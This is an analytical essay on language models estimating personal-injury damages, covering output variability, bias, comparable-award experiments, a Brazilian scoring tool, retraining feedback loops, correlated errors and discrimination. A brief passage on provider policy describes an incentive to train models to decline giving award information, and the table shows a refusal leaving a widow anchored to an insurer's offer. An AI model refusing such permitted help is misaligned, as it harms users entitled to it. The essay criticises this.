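The simplest source of variation is chance. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce $50,000 on one run and $70,000 on the next. A user who asks only once cannot see this variation. Taking the median of many runs removes most of it, and would have kept Gemini's $325 million award from affecting the result.

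Rewording a prompt can shift all of a model's answers. In the study of human time, Mistral Large 3 gave average sums between $9 and $18 across continents under two versions of the prompt, but exactly $25 for all 193 countries under a third. Because $25 was the highest sum allowed, the identical answers would hide any differences above it. Irrelevant sentences can also affect answers. Harvard Law School describes an experiment in which Carissa Chen put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. Adding a remark such as "Red is the best color in the world" affected answers about whether a tomato is a vegetable.

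Some changes to a prompt's wording assign the model a role. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which simulates jurors with different profiles in criminal cases, found that their decisions varied with their ideology and their affinity with the defendant. A vendor who chooses the profiles of an AI jury therefore influences its verdict, as lawyers try to do when they select real jurors.

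The choice of model can matter more than any of this. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 answers from five models about whether a business should break a contract when it could profit even after paying full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent of the time. All the models correctly calculated the point at which breaking the contract would pay, about $2,001, so arithmetic errors do not explain the disagreement.

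Rizner works for Filevine, a company that sells legal AI, but the result doesn't obviously make its products look good. Telling the models to act as the client's lawyer raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21. The effect of wording depends on the model, so a prompt that one court had tested carefully could have the opposite effect in another court's software.

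Models also differ in the price they put on minor suffering. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with inconveniences such as a long walk or a wait for food. It defined a model's price as the sum it would accept half the time. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted modest sums, while Claude and GPT-4o required considerably more. Yet five of the six each set roughly similar prices for an hour's wait and an extra five-kilometre walk, which takes about an hour. Like jurors, the models seem to have judged sensibly how bad the inconveniences were relative to one another, without agreeing on how many euros they were worth.

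Companies change their models, sometimes without changing the name that users see. Chen warned that the same commercial product could give a different answer to an identical question within a few months. An injured person who used a model to check an offer in March might get a different figure in September, even with no new facts about her injury. An appeal court might be unable to reproduce the number that a trial judge relied on. Rizner suggests that parties who expect to use AI agree in advance on a "model of record", but that works only if the developer keeps that version available.

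### What a consistent model leaves unknown

When a model gives almost the same sum on every run, it is tempting to treat the small spread as a margin of error. But repeated runs measure only the model's noise. If *b* is its bias and *σ* is the standard deviation between runs, the typical error of an average of *n* runs is

√(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Suppose the right figure for the leg is $50,000, and the model's answers average $25,000 with a standard deviation of $5,000. A single run has a typical error of about $25,500. Averaging a hundred runs gives a very precise estimate of the model's average answer, but it lowers the typical error only to about $25,000, because averaging removes only the random part of the error.

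The comparison with human jurors can also mislead, because Fraser's mock jurors were different people with different lives, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 768 answers all came from one system. This is like questioning one juror 768 times and wiping her memory after each answer, which would not show that jurors agree with one another. Disagreement between models is a closer equivalent to disagreement between people, and Liu's five models differed by a factor of almost three before the effect of the company's prestige is considered.

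A plausible explanation doesn't show that a model's figure is right. In the Strasbourg benchmark, models' legal reasoning often looked plausible when the award they suggested was badly off, and a model can reliably repeat both a good explanation and a bad figure. Wide disagreement among jurors at least shows a claimant that her award is hard to predict. But if she asks a chatbot five times and gets $25,000 each time, she may accept an offer of $24,000 without learning that another model would have given $80,000.

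## How a model should answer when asked for a figure

A woman in Scotland has lost her husband in an accident at work. His employer's insurer offers her £45,000 for her grief, and she asks a chatbot what her claim is worth. In England, a model would only have to report the sum fixed by law, and in New York, that the law doesn't compensate grief. Scottish courts decide the amount case by case, so a model could answer in several ways. The table shows five, with invented sums.

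| Response | Sample answer | Cost to the widow |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | "I can't value a legal claim. A solicitor can advise you." | Until she finds a solicitor, the insurer's figure is the only one she has. |
| Explain the law without a sum | "You can claim for your grief, for your distress at what your husband went through before he died, and for losing his company and guidance. Your children can claim separately. A judge or jury decides the amounts." | She knows what to claim for but can't tell whether £45,000 is low. |
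| List comparable awards | "A widow of 34 with two children received £130,000 in 2024. A widow of 58 received £95,000 in 2022. A widow of 71, who had separated from her husband, received £40,000 in 2021." | She has to work out which case is most like hers, and she didn't choose the cases. |
| Give a range with its source and spread | "I found 14 Scottish awards to widows since 2018. In today's money they run from £40,000 to £150,000, and half of them are between £85,000 and £120,000." | She may treat the middle of the range as a promise, or settle for the bottom. |
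| Recommend a single sum | "You should get £100,000." | She can't see how uncertain the figure is. |

Refusing to give a figure is less cautious than it looks, because it leaves the insurer's offer unchallenged as the widow's anchor. The insurer gains if she accepts, and it may have used software and thousands of past settlements to set the offer. But a confident answer of £100,000 could also harm her. If the insurer then raises its offer to £90,000, she may turn it down and go through a trial because a chatbot gave her a higher figure.

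If nobody has told her that the children have claims of their own, the second answer could bring the family more money than refining her own figure would.

### What earlier awards do to a new one

No published trial appears to have tested these five answers on claimants. The closest evidence comes from mock jurors, who had to set an award rather than decide whether to accept one.

In 1997 Michael Saks and colleagues gave mock jurors different kinds of information about awards for similar injuries. Some saw the average award, some the range that contained 80 per cent of awards, some both, and some four example awards. Others saw only a legal cap, or nothing. Sanders (2006), in *Why Do Proposals Designed to Control Variability in General Damages (Generally) Fall*, reports that every kind of information about past awards made the new awards less variable without changing their size. The cap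 sometimes made awards both larger and more variable, perhaps because jurors took the maximum as a hint about how much to award.

Saks and colleagues used past awards that matched the case. Someone has to choose comparable awards, so a lawyer who distrusts them will ask what happens when they don't match. Bavli and Mozer tested this on a much larger scale in *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering* (2019), with about 5,500 people in a first experiment and 2,500 in a second. They recruited participants online and gave each a one-paragraph case to read. One case was about Emma, a 29-year-old mother dying of cancer because a company had dumped waste in a river. The other was a punitive damages case about a faulty airbag.

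Most participants also read that the judge had told them about earlier awards in similar cases, which they were free to use or ignore. A pilot study had put the median award for Emma at $2 million, so the accurate lists centred on that figure. One list ran from $1.12 million to $4.7 million, and a wider one ran from $200,000 to $15 million. Other participants saw a range or only an average. Bavli and Mozer then skewed the information. In the first experiment they halved the figures for Emma and divided those in the airbag case by ten, and in the second they roughly tripled both.

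Guidance had its clearest effect on extreme awards. The share of participants who gave Emma more than $100 million fell from 4.1 per cent without guidance to 1.3 per cent with it. In the airbag case, the share who awarded more than $50 million fell from 5.2 to 0.9 per cent.

The effect of guidance on ordinary disagreement depended on the list. Without guidance, the middle half of the awards for Emma ran from $50,000 to $5 million. The wide lists sometimes increased this range, which makes sense, since they presented $10 million and $15 million as normal sums. In the second experiment, where the lists were narrower, guidance reduced the spread throughout.

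Accurate lists did not significantly change the median award, though results for other measures of the typical award were mixed. Skewed lists moved awards in the direction of the skew, and narrow skewed lists moved them further than wide ones. So if a model gives the widow a range that is wrong, a narrow range does more harm than a wide one.

### When a skewed list still helps

Most surprisingly, even skewed lists reduced error. Bavli and Mozer measured error as the average squared distance from the typical unguided award, which counts both noise and bias. On that measure, every form of guidance reduced error in both experiments, though two of the improvements in the second could be due to chance.

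Much of this came from the extreme awards. Ten of the 244 people who valued Emma's suffering without guidance awarded more than $100 million. By a rough calculation, those ten account for about four-fifths of the group's squared error, even after the researchers capped their awards at $100 million. A trial judge would probably have reduced such awards anyway, but guidance still reduced the error when Bavli and Mozer repeated some of the comparisons with awards for Emma capped at $10 million.

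The arithmetic shows when this should hold. Suppose unguided awards are right on average. If guidance lowers their standard deviation from *σ*₀ to *σ*₁ but shifts the average by *b*, the typical error falls only if

*b*² < *σ*₀² − *σ*₁²

Suppose the right award for an injury is $100,000. If jurors' awards have a standard deviation of $80,000 and a list halves that spread, the list can shift the average award up to about $69,000 away from the right figure and still reduce the typical error. If experienced judges' awards start with a standard deviation of $20,000 and the list halves that spread too, it can shift their average by only about $17,000. The same skewed list could therefore improve jurors' awards and make judges' awards worse.

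Judges' and lawyers' figures seem to be less noisy than jurors' to begin with. Sanders reports that, in a study by Wissler and colleagues, a statistical model explained 58 per cent of the variation in defence lawyers' figures, 48 per cent for plaintiffs' lawyers, 42 per cent for judges and 23 per cent for jurors.

Treating noise and bias as interchangeable also hides who loses from the error. Noise favours some claimants and hurts others. If an insurer picks comparable cases with awards that run 30 per cent low, every claimant loses and the insurer gains. Bavli and Mozer argue that courts should care about the distance from the right award whatever its source, except when the bias is by race or sex. That is reasonable for a court that picks its cases in good faith, but much less so for a tool that one side supplies. Their measure also treats the typical unguided award as correct. They chose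 this for convenience and don't claim that the typical award is just.

### Averages, ranges and words

Bavli and Mozer found no reliable overall difference between showing people an average, a range or a list. But people who saw only an average tended to agree with each other more, apparently because they took a single figure as a sign that earlier juries had agreed too.

A single average can give a badly wrong impression of what victims receive. In the Florida and Kansas City verdicts that Randall Bovbjerg and colleagues collected, one category covered serious permanent injuries such as the loss of a limb or an eye. The average award for pain and suffering in that category was $386,000 in 1987 dollars, but a quarter of the victims received $9,000 or less, and another quarter received $598,000 or more. If a chatbot had answered only "$386,000", the user would have had almost no idea of what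 to expect, even though the average was accurate.

Verbal guidance alone seems to have less effect than a figure. Hans, Reed and colleagues, in *Guiding Jurors' Damage Award Decisions*, ran three experiments in which the plaintiff's lawyer in a concussion case gave mock jurors no guidance, verbal guidance, numbers or both. The idea came from a trial consultant who advised lawyers, where the law allows, to replace a phrase like "a great deal of money" with one like "more like a million dollars".

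Even without guidance, the jurors gave more for the severe concussion than for the mild one, so guidance did not make them better at telling the two apart. But numerical guidance, with or without the verbal guidance, made awards for the severe injury less variable in all three experiments. The jurors also found the guidance helpful, especially when it combined words and numbers.

This is a reason for a model to do more than explain the law. The widow probably knows better than any model how serious her loss is, but she doesn't know how much Scottish courts award for it. However, the figures in these experiments came from the plaintiff's lawyer, so although the experiments show that a figure can bring jurors' amounts closer together, they don't show that those amounts are right.

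Seeing comparable awards may also help people to reason about their own, or at least make them more likely to explain it. Bavli and Mozer let participants explain their award if they wished. The share who did so rose from 72 to 78 per cent when they had seen earlier awards. The researchers think guidance may encourage more analytical thinking, but a juror who copies an earlier figure can also explain the award easily by citing it.

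### Soppia's twelve scores

A single recommended sum would be easier to defend if the model showed how it reached the figure. Soppia, the set of prompts by the Brazilian labour judge Araujo, tries to do this for injuries at work. The user supplies the facts and evidence, and the model scores the case from 1 to 5 on each of the labour code's 12 criteria, giving reasons. For eight criteria, such as the severity of suffering, more means a higher score. The other four are reversed, so an employer who did nothing to help the victim scores 5. The model multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

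The scores below are invented, for a warehouse worker with a crushed hand. The weights are Araujo's.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery (reversed) | 2.5 | 4 | 10.0 |
| Extent and duration of the effects | 2.0 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Nature of the right that the employer violated | 1.5 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Intensity of suffering or humiliation | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Intent or fault | 1.2 | 3 | 3.6 |
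| Effects on personal and social life | 1.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Circumstances of the event | 1.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Economic situation of both sides | 1.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Forgiveness by the victim (reversed) | 1.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Efforts to reduce the harm (reversed) | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Apology or retraction (reversed) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Publicity | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **49.8** |

Totals can range from 14.6 to 73 points. From 33 to 50 points, the harm is "medium" and compensation is capped at 5 times the worker's monthly salary. From 51 to 68, it is "severe" and the cap is 20 times the salary. The worker's total is 49.8, so his injury is medium. If the model had scored his suffering 4 instead of 3, the total would be 51.3 and the injury would be severe. On a salary of 3,000 reais a month, that one-point change would raise the cap from 15,000 to 60,000 reais.

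Soppia softens the jump by adjusting the suggestion within each band, so a total near the bottom of the severe band should lead to a sum near the bottom of that range. The salary multiples come from the Brazilian labour code, so legislators decided how far apart the ceilings are, while Araujo decided how many points it takes to reach each one.

He also set the weights, drawing on his experience as a judge and his knowledge of case law. He presents them as a starting point and invites lawyers to argue for different ones. That invitation is valuable because lawyers have grounds to object. Recovery and duration both largely measure whether the injury is permanent, and together they make up 31 per cent of the total weight. Forgiveness can change the total by up to 4 points and suffering by up to 6. Forgiving an employer could therefore lower a worker's total by two-thirds as much as having the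 mildest suffering instead of the worst. The code makes forgiveness relevant but doesn't require that ratio.

Visible weights let people see where a figure came from, but the figure could as easily have been a different one. A second judge with a different career might weight suffering at 2.5 and recovery at 1.5, and Araujo accepts that other judges can recalibrate the tool. If many did, the same crushed hand would get different totals in different courtrooms.

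The weights also don't determine the scores, which are still a matter of judgement. The model may rate the worker's suffering a 3 on one run and a 4 on another. Araujo uses Soppia in his own work and argues that it reduces noise, but he reports no test of this. Researchers could easily test it by having several judges assess the same files with and without Soppia and comparing the spread of their awards. The weights would have a firmer basis if they came from a large set of judgments, as the values in the Milan tables did, though they would inherit any bias in those judgments.

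### What a claimant needs

For a claimant without a lawyer, a good answer would combine three of the five responses. It would explain who can claim, give a range with the number and dates of the cases behind it, and name the few closest cases so that an adviser could check them. To help the widow judge the offer without telling her what her grief is worth, it could then add a sentence such as "Only one of the 14 awards was below £45,000."

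The model should work out the range before it reads the offer, because a number in the prompt can pull its answer toward that number. It should also warn the user that the range is based on awards to people who won. Her husband's employer may deny fault, and a trial could cost her money and take more than a year. If the model can find only two similar awards, it should describe both and give no range.

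Some providers' rules complicate this kind of help. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibited using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The company said that ChatGPT would still help people understand legal information. A list of past awards is fairly clearly information, "you should get £100,000" looks like advice, and the sentence about the 14 awards falls somewhere in between. A provider that wants to avoid complaints has a reason to train its model to decline, even though the refusal harms the widow.

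At least one government, Australia's, has been bolder. It supports Amica, an online service that uses AI to suggest how separating couples might divide their property. Amica bases its suggestions on the length of the relationship, what each person contributed and what each will need. But a house and a pension have market values, so the couple can check much of the calculation. Amica also addresses both sides at once, while a chatbot that answers only the widow gives the insurer no chance to correct it.

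### Lawyers and jurors

A lawyer can use a longer and rougher answer because she can read the judgments, discard the ones that don't fit and notice if the model has invented a case. The best response for her is the full list of awards, including those that hurt her client's claim, because the other side will find them. A range is useful for advising on settlement, as long as she can open the cases it is based on.

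A model should not give a figure to a juror who consults it privately, because neither side could challenge a number it never saw. American judges also routinely tell jurors not to do their own research. If jurors are to have comparable awards, the court should provide them openly. Bavli and Mozer suggest that each side propose cases, that the judge choose the final set, and that jurors see a short summary of the facts of each. A model could search for candidate cases, but both sides' lawyers would be able to object before the jury saw anything.

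In 1989, Bovbjerg and colleagues proposed a variant in which jurors would receive up to ten standard descriptions of injuries, each with a sum attached, and be told that none would fit their case exactly. This would give jurors a scale without pointing them to one award. Both reforms have been slow to gain support. Hans and colleagues think comparable-case guidance is unlikely to be adopted because political resistance to changing the civil jury is strong, and they add that it is still unclear which cases count as alike.

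### Judges and the rules on their tools

Judges already compare awards. New York's appeal courts must decide whether a jury's award "deviates materially" from reasonable compensation, and they do this by comparing it with awards in similar cases. In one case Sanders describes, a man lost an arm in a boating accident, and the appeal court cut his award for pain and suffering from $2 million to $1.2 million after looking at eleven similar cases. In 2001 Judge Richard Posner argued in *Jutzi-Johnson v. United States* that trial judges should also have to state in their opinions which awards they considered comparable.

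That would be a good rule for a judge who uses a model. The judgment would name the cases, so a party could appeal on the ground that the model had missed closer ones. The judge could also write down how serious the harm is, and why, before looking at any sum. The comparable awards could then help the judge set the sum, with less risk of a number influencing the judge's view of the injury.

*Assessment of damages ex machina?* lists data quality, explainability and respect for full compensation among its conditions for responsible use. A single sum from a model does not meet any of these conditions by itself.

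Official guidance mostly leaves the choice of answer to the judge. The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI in December 2023. It told judges they were personally responsible for material produced in their name and advised against using chatbots for legal research. Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted rules in March 2025 on how courts develop, use and govern AI.

The Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice, known as CEPEJ, keeps a register of digital tools for courts. Its *2ème rapport sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle (IA) dans le système judiciaire* (2026) counts 176 of them, mostly European. Of the 51 tools CEPEJ added in 2025, 33 support decisions, a category that includes programs for calculating sentences and compensation. Nobody had reported a tool that decided cases without human supervision. CEPEJ also found that countries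 had no systematic way to collect data on what these tools do. A court system could therefore adopt a damages calculator and never learn whether awards had become lower or more consistent.

The European Union's AI Act should fill part of this gap. Its high-risk category includes systems that courts use to research facts and law and to apply the law to a case, which would cover a model that suggests damages to a judge. The duties for such systems include an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights. These duties were due to start in mid-2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

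This category depends on who uses the system, so it covers tools for courts and similar dispute resolution but not a general chatbot that answers a widow at home. The same model could suggest a figure of £100,000 to both a judge and the widow, and only the judge's version would need the assessment. Yet the widow may have nobody to check the figure before she signs, while the judge has a law library, two opposing lawyers and an appeal court to catch a mistake.

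## What happens when many decisions rely on the same model

Suppose Scottish judges, insurers making offers to bereaved families, and widows checking those offers all ask the same model what a husband's death is worth. Their figures will differ less than before. But the model will also influence each new award, and when its developer retrains it on those awards, it will learn partly from its own earlier suggestions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop. It can lead to *lock-in*, in which new decisions follow past valuations and so perpetuate them.

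### An illustration with the broken leg

All the numbers in this illustration are invented. Judges' own views of what the cyclist's leg injury is worth average $50,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000. A model that learned from older awards suggests $25,000 to all of them. Each judge gives the model a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

award = (1 − *w*) × judge's own view + *w* × model figure

Every judge sees the same model figure, so the awards differ only because the judges' own views differ, and the spread of awards shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its former size. The developer then replaces the model figure with the average of the new awards. This moves the figure towards the judges' current views, but the remaining gap is still *w* times its former size.

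| Weight on the model | Spread of awards | Average award in the first round | Retrainings before the gap halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $50,000 | Not applicable |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | $37,500 | 1 |
| 0.9 | $2,000 | $27,500 | Between 6 and 7 |
| 1 | $0 | $25,000 | The gap never closes |

At a weight of 0.9, the spread falls by 90 per cent at once. But the gap would take about twenty years to halve if the developer retrained the model every three years, the interval the French draft reform proposed for updating its reference.

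If $50,000 is the right figure, the typical error in the first round is $20,000 without the model, about $16,000 at a weight of 0.5 and about $22,600 at 0.9. At 0.9, the average award then keeps moving closer to $50,000 while the spread of awards stays small. By the ninth round, 24 years later, the typical error is slightly smaller at 0.9 than at 0.5. Later claimants would benefit from the consistency of the higher weight, but people injured in the first decade would bear larger errors.

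How much a judge relied on the software's figure would depend on how busy she was and how the software presented it, not on a number she had chosen. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a field experiment in which people followed AI recommendations more often when a written justification came with them. The recommendations improved on human decisions only when they came without a justification.

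*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses retraining with a formula of the same form and shows how to detect a model's influence from three successive versions. In the illustration, at a weight of 0.9, the first three model figures are $25,000, $27,500 and $29,750. An auditor could find the weight by dividing the second increase by the first. Dividing the first increase by (1 − 0.9) then gives the original gap of $25,000 between the model's figure and the judges' own, so the auditor could work out that judges really favour $50,000 without asking them.

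The method is sensitive to chance variation, though. If the second figure were $200 higher by chance and the third followed from it, the same calculation would put judges' opinion at about $40,500. Hardt points out that the method also fails if opinion is changing.

### What the illustration leaves out

Inflation makes the lag worse. Suppose prices and the amounts judges think right both rise by 3 per cent a year, and the developer retrains every three years without adjusting old awards for inflation. At a weight of 0.9, awards would settle at about 57 per cent of what judges thought right. The developer can easily fix this with a price index. A real change in opinion, such as greater concern about psychological injury, would cause the same kind of lag, but no index exists to correct for it.

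On appeal, a higher court can change the level of awards in a single judgment, as the English Court of Appeal did in *Heil v Rankin*, but the model's suggested awards would stay at the old level until its developer updated it.

The illustration also assumes that the developer sees every case. Finley (2004), in *The Hidden Victims of Tort Reform*, reports that fewer than 5 per cent of American medical malpractice cases went to trial, and that plaintiffs won 23 per cent of those tried in 1996. At those rates, about one case in a hundred produced an award that a model could learn from. Most of the others settled or failed, and parties who settle may already have consulted the model.

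Lawyers would adapt too. Sharkey argues in the *New York University Law Review* that where the law caps noneconomic damages, lawyers pursue economic losses more vigorously and juries award more for them. If a model undervalued pain, claimants might recover some of the shortfall as future care costs. This would help them, but the recorded value of pain would stay too low.

### Several models, similar mistakes

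Competition between developers would help most if their models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas by chance they would have done so a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

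Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At that correlation, averaging three equally good models reduces the typical error by only about 8 per cent, compared with 42 per cent if their errors were independent.

These tests used questions with right answers, and models can disagree about money, as Liu's five models did over compensation for discrimination. But even if models convert the seriousness of a harm into dollars at different rates, they could all undervalue the same kinds of harm.

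Shared errors matter most in the total across many awards. If 1,000 judges each make one award that misses the right figure by about $20,000 in a random direction, most of the errors cancel, and the total paid is typically off by about $630,000. If one model makes all 1,000 awards $20,000 too low, claimants lose $20 million in total.

The best-known theoretical result on *algorithmic monoculture*, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers, concerns hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under certain conditions, each firm does best by using the algorithm, yet the two firms hire worse people on average than if both had used their own rankings.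 When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take its second choice, but an independent ranking might have led that firm to a better candidate.

Courts don't compete for claimants, so this result doesn't carry over directly, and neither do the most reassuring replies to it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that with a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm changes who is left unemployed but not how many. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. But the number of awards isn't fixed, so if a model undervalues miscarriage, every woman who claims for one can receive less without any other claimant gaining.

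Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm may explore too little. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, a run of bad luck could make them all abandon the better option. Groups that kept separate records identified the better option more often.

Claims for damages could go wrong in a similar way. If a model values a miscarriage at $5,000 and a case costs $15,000 to bring, lawyers will turn it down. No judge will then hear the evidence, and the developer will have no new award to learn from. In the illustration, the gap eventually closes at any weight below 1, but only because cases keep reaching court.

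### When old opinions look like new evidence

The judges in the illustration keep their own views whatever figure the model produces, but lock-in would be stronger if the model changed those views. Suppose a judge learns from a model that $25,000 is the average of 200 recent awards. She may take this as the opinion of 200 colleagues, even if 150 of them mostly followed the model's previous figure.

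Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe this double counting mathematically. One model and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The model gives each person's stated belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the model's belief a weight λ₂. The group becomes confident in a false answer, however much evidence its members collect, if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

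With 100 people, the condition is met if both weights are slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that larger groups do not automatically meet it, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 artificial people consulted an authority that in fact summarised their own views. On all four controversial topics tested, the group ended up near one extreme. But one small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, played both the authority and all 100 people, and real people would probably not converge so readily.

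The researchers' evidence from real users is mixed. In a year of conversations with ChatGPT models, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to fall faster when new versions arrived. Yet over the whole period, that variety rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant drop after updates. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

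Spiro looked for a similar effect on a forecasting website and found no clear sign that people's predictions had moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. The test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it could have missed a real effect of that size. Nobody appears to have tested whether judges' or jurors' views of suffering change in this way.

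Three Google DeepMind researchers have modelled what happens when circumstances keep changing. In the simulation by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, each person has an assistant that learns their past values and pulls them back towards those values. In a simplified version with one person, their formula for the lag is

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × *k*)

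where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ how fast it updates and *k* how fast the person learns from their surroundings. With the default settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the person is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without an assistant. Updating five times as fast cuts the lag to 24. The researchers assumed the pull, so this cannot show that real assistants have one, but it does suggest that frequent retraining would help.

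Tracking where evidence came from may help more. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests this in a simulated loop where people repeat AI reports without adding evidence. Teaching models to account for where each report came from reduced errors by about 65 to 91 per cent on average, depending on the model and the measure.

More simply, each judge could record her own figure before seeing the model's, and the developer could retrain on the judges' figures instead of the final awards. In the illustration, this would close the gap after one retraining and keep the awards just as consistent. It would work only if judges formed their own view first instead of remembering what the model had suggested last time.

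### What past awards would carry forward

A slow correction does the most harm where the old awards were unjust. *Torts and Discrimination* (Avraham and Yuracko, 2017) explains that American courts often calculate damages with statistical tables that separate people by race and sex. These tables mostly affect lost earnings, but *Is Race- and Sex-Based Targeting Efficient?* (Avraham, 2015) notes that life expectancy also affects damages for future pain.

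A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship, gives life expectancies of 81.2 years for a white girl born in 2014 and 72.5 for a Black boy. If a court awarded $5,000 for each year of a lifelong injury from birth, she would get $406,000 and he $362,500. The prospect of fewer years of pain does not fully justify his smaller award, because he may live to 90 and the average partly reflects disadvantages that a court has no reason to build into the amount.

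Lower awards can also lead to more injuries. Avraham imagines a bus company that sends its safest buses and best drivers to schools for white boys, because injuring Black girls costs less.

The direct evidence on race and awards is limited. A RAND study of 9,000 civil jury trials in Cook County, Illinois, between 1959 and 1979 found that Black plaintiffs received about three-quarters as much as comparable white plaintiffs. Avraham warns that the wider evidence is mixed. In one simulated case, students awarded more to a white plaintiff, while adults eligible for jury service awarded more to a Black one.

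Gilboa and Kricheli-Katz found lower awards for Black men but not for Black women. A developer who corrected for this by raising every Black claimant's figure equally would create a new error for Black women. The defendant's race can also matter. Cardi, Hans and Parks (2020) found that participants who scored high on a test of implicit racial bias recommended higher awards against Black defendants than against white ones.

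The main problem for women may be the legal limits on awards for noneconomic harm. Finley found that juries gave women more than men for this harm, although men received more in total. Sexual assault, infertility and the loss of a pregnancy may cost a woman little in wages, so most of her damages are for suffering. University at Buffalo's *Caps on Non-Economic Loss Damages Would Unfairly Penalize Women, Minorities, Elderly* (2003) reports Finley's finding that noneconomic loss made up more than 90 per cent of the average award to sexually assaulted women.

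Caps on noneconomic damages reduce awards more for women, retired people and the families of children who die. A model trained on capped payments could keep reproducing the cap after legislators repealed it.

Low income can have a similar effect. In a comment on Lubet's *Stop Using Race and Sex-Based Data to Calculate Personal Injury Damages* (2021), Valerie Hans wrote that tables that reduce estimates of lost earnings probably reduce awards for pain too. If a lawyer values pain at three times financial losses, someone who lost $20,000 in wages will ask for $60,000, while someone with the same injury who lost $50,000 will ask for $150,000.

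Past awards contain little information about harms that courts were slow to recognise. *Caps on Noneconomic Damages and the Female Plaintiff* describes how courts long disfavoured claims for emotional injury, which women often brought. Retraining a model can gradually raise a figure that is too low, but it cannot create a category for claims that judges dismissed.

### Correcting a model and correcting people

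Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove. If a test that changed only claimants' names showed that a model gave Black men 15 per cent less, its developer could correct the model before the next claimant used it. A jury can't be tested this way because it decides one case and then disbands.

The test only compares claimants with one another, so it cannot show whether the model undervalues everyone's pain. It can also miss bias in the files themselves. *The Color of Pain* (Gilboa, 2022) draws on studies in which medical staff tended to see Black patients' injuries as less severe. A model could treat identical files the same way and still give a Black claimant too little because his doctor had recorded severe pain as moderate.

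*Innovating with Generative AI* recommends that companies choosing between new ideas train AI on later results, such as sales, instead of past panels' decisions, which carry the panels' biases. Courts have no such results to use, because nothing that happens later shows what a year of pain was worth. Where results are unavailable, the article suggests using AI to make the strongest case for an idea before people score it. A court could similarly ask a model for the best arguments for a higher and a lower award, without asking for a figure.

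Human judges entrench old values too. *Disparities on the Basis of Nationality, Ethnicity, and Gender* analyses 236 Israeli road accident judgments from 1978 to 2018, controlling for the victims' occupations and their earnings at the time of the accident. Judges estimated lower future earnings for Arabs, Mizrahi Jews and women than for similar Ashkenazi Jewish men, although Israel prohibits the use of statistics based on race or sex.

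Judges who follow precedent are also in a feedback loop, and nobody has measured how much weight they give to past awards. American jurors are largely outside this loop because they don't see other juries' awards, and they bring current opinion to each case.

### Who can change the figure

| Source of the figure | Who can change it | How an outsider can object |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule set by law | Legislators or ministers | Campaign, vote or challenge it in court |
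| Courts' own practice | Judges, especially on appeal | Appeal, or argue for a different sum in a new case |
| Private company's model | The company | Complain, stop using it or sue |

Published schedules can keep old values in place as firmly as any model. *Are Medical Malpractice Damages Caps Constitutional?* describes California's 1975 flat cap of $250,000 on noneconomic damages for malpractice. Legislators did not raise the cap until 2022, when inflation had reduced it to less than a fifth of its original value. But the figure was public, so anyone could calculate how much value it had lost.

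People can also contest such a limit in public. In 2026 the Maryland Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, cited Finley's research in testimony to state legislators against Maryland's cap. Trial lawyers gain from higher awards, but their opponents could read the argument and answer it.

To change a court's practice, a claimant must be able to afford an appeal, and insurers can avoid a ruling by settling the cases they expect to lose. But when a court decides an appeal, it gives reasons that later claimants can use.

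In an afternoon, a company could correct a racial gap in its model's figures, or lower every figure by 10 per cent without telling anyone. Insurers could already lower settlement offers by adjusting the claims software Colossus. Hedden and Raghavan caution that no central planner chooses the right algorithm for the whole market, so a company's customers and its own interests will influence which errors it fixes. If its main customers are insurers, they have little reason to complain about figures that are too low.

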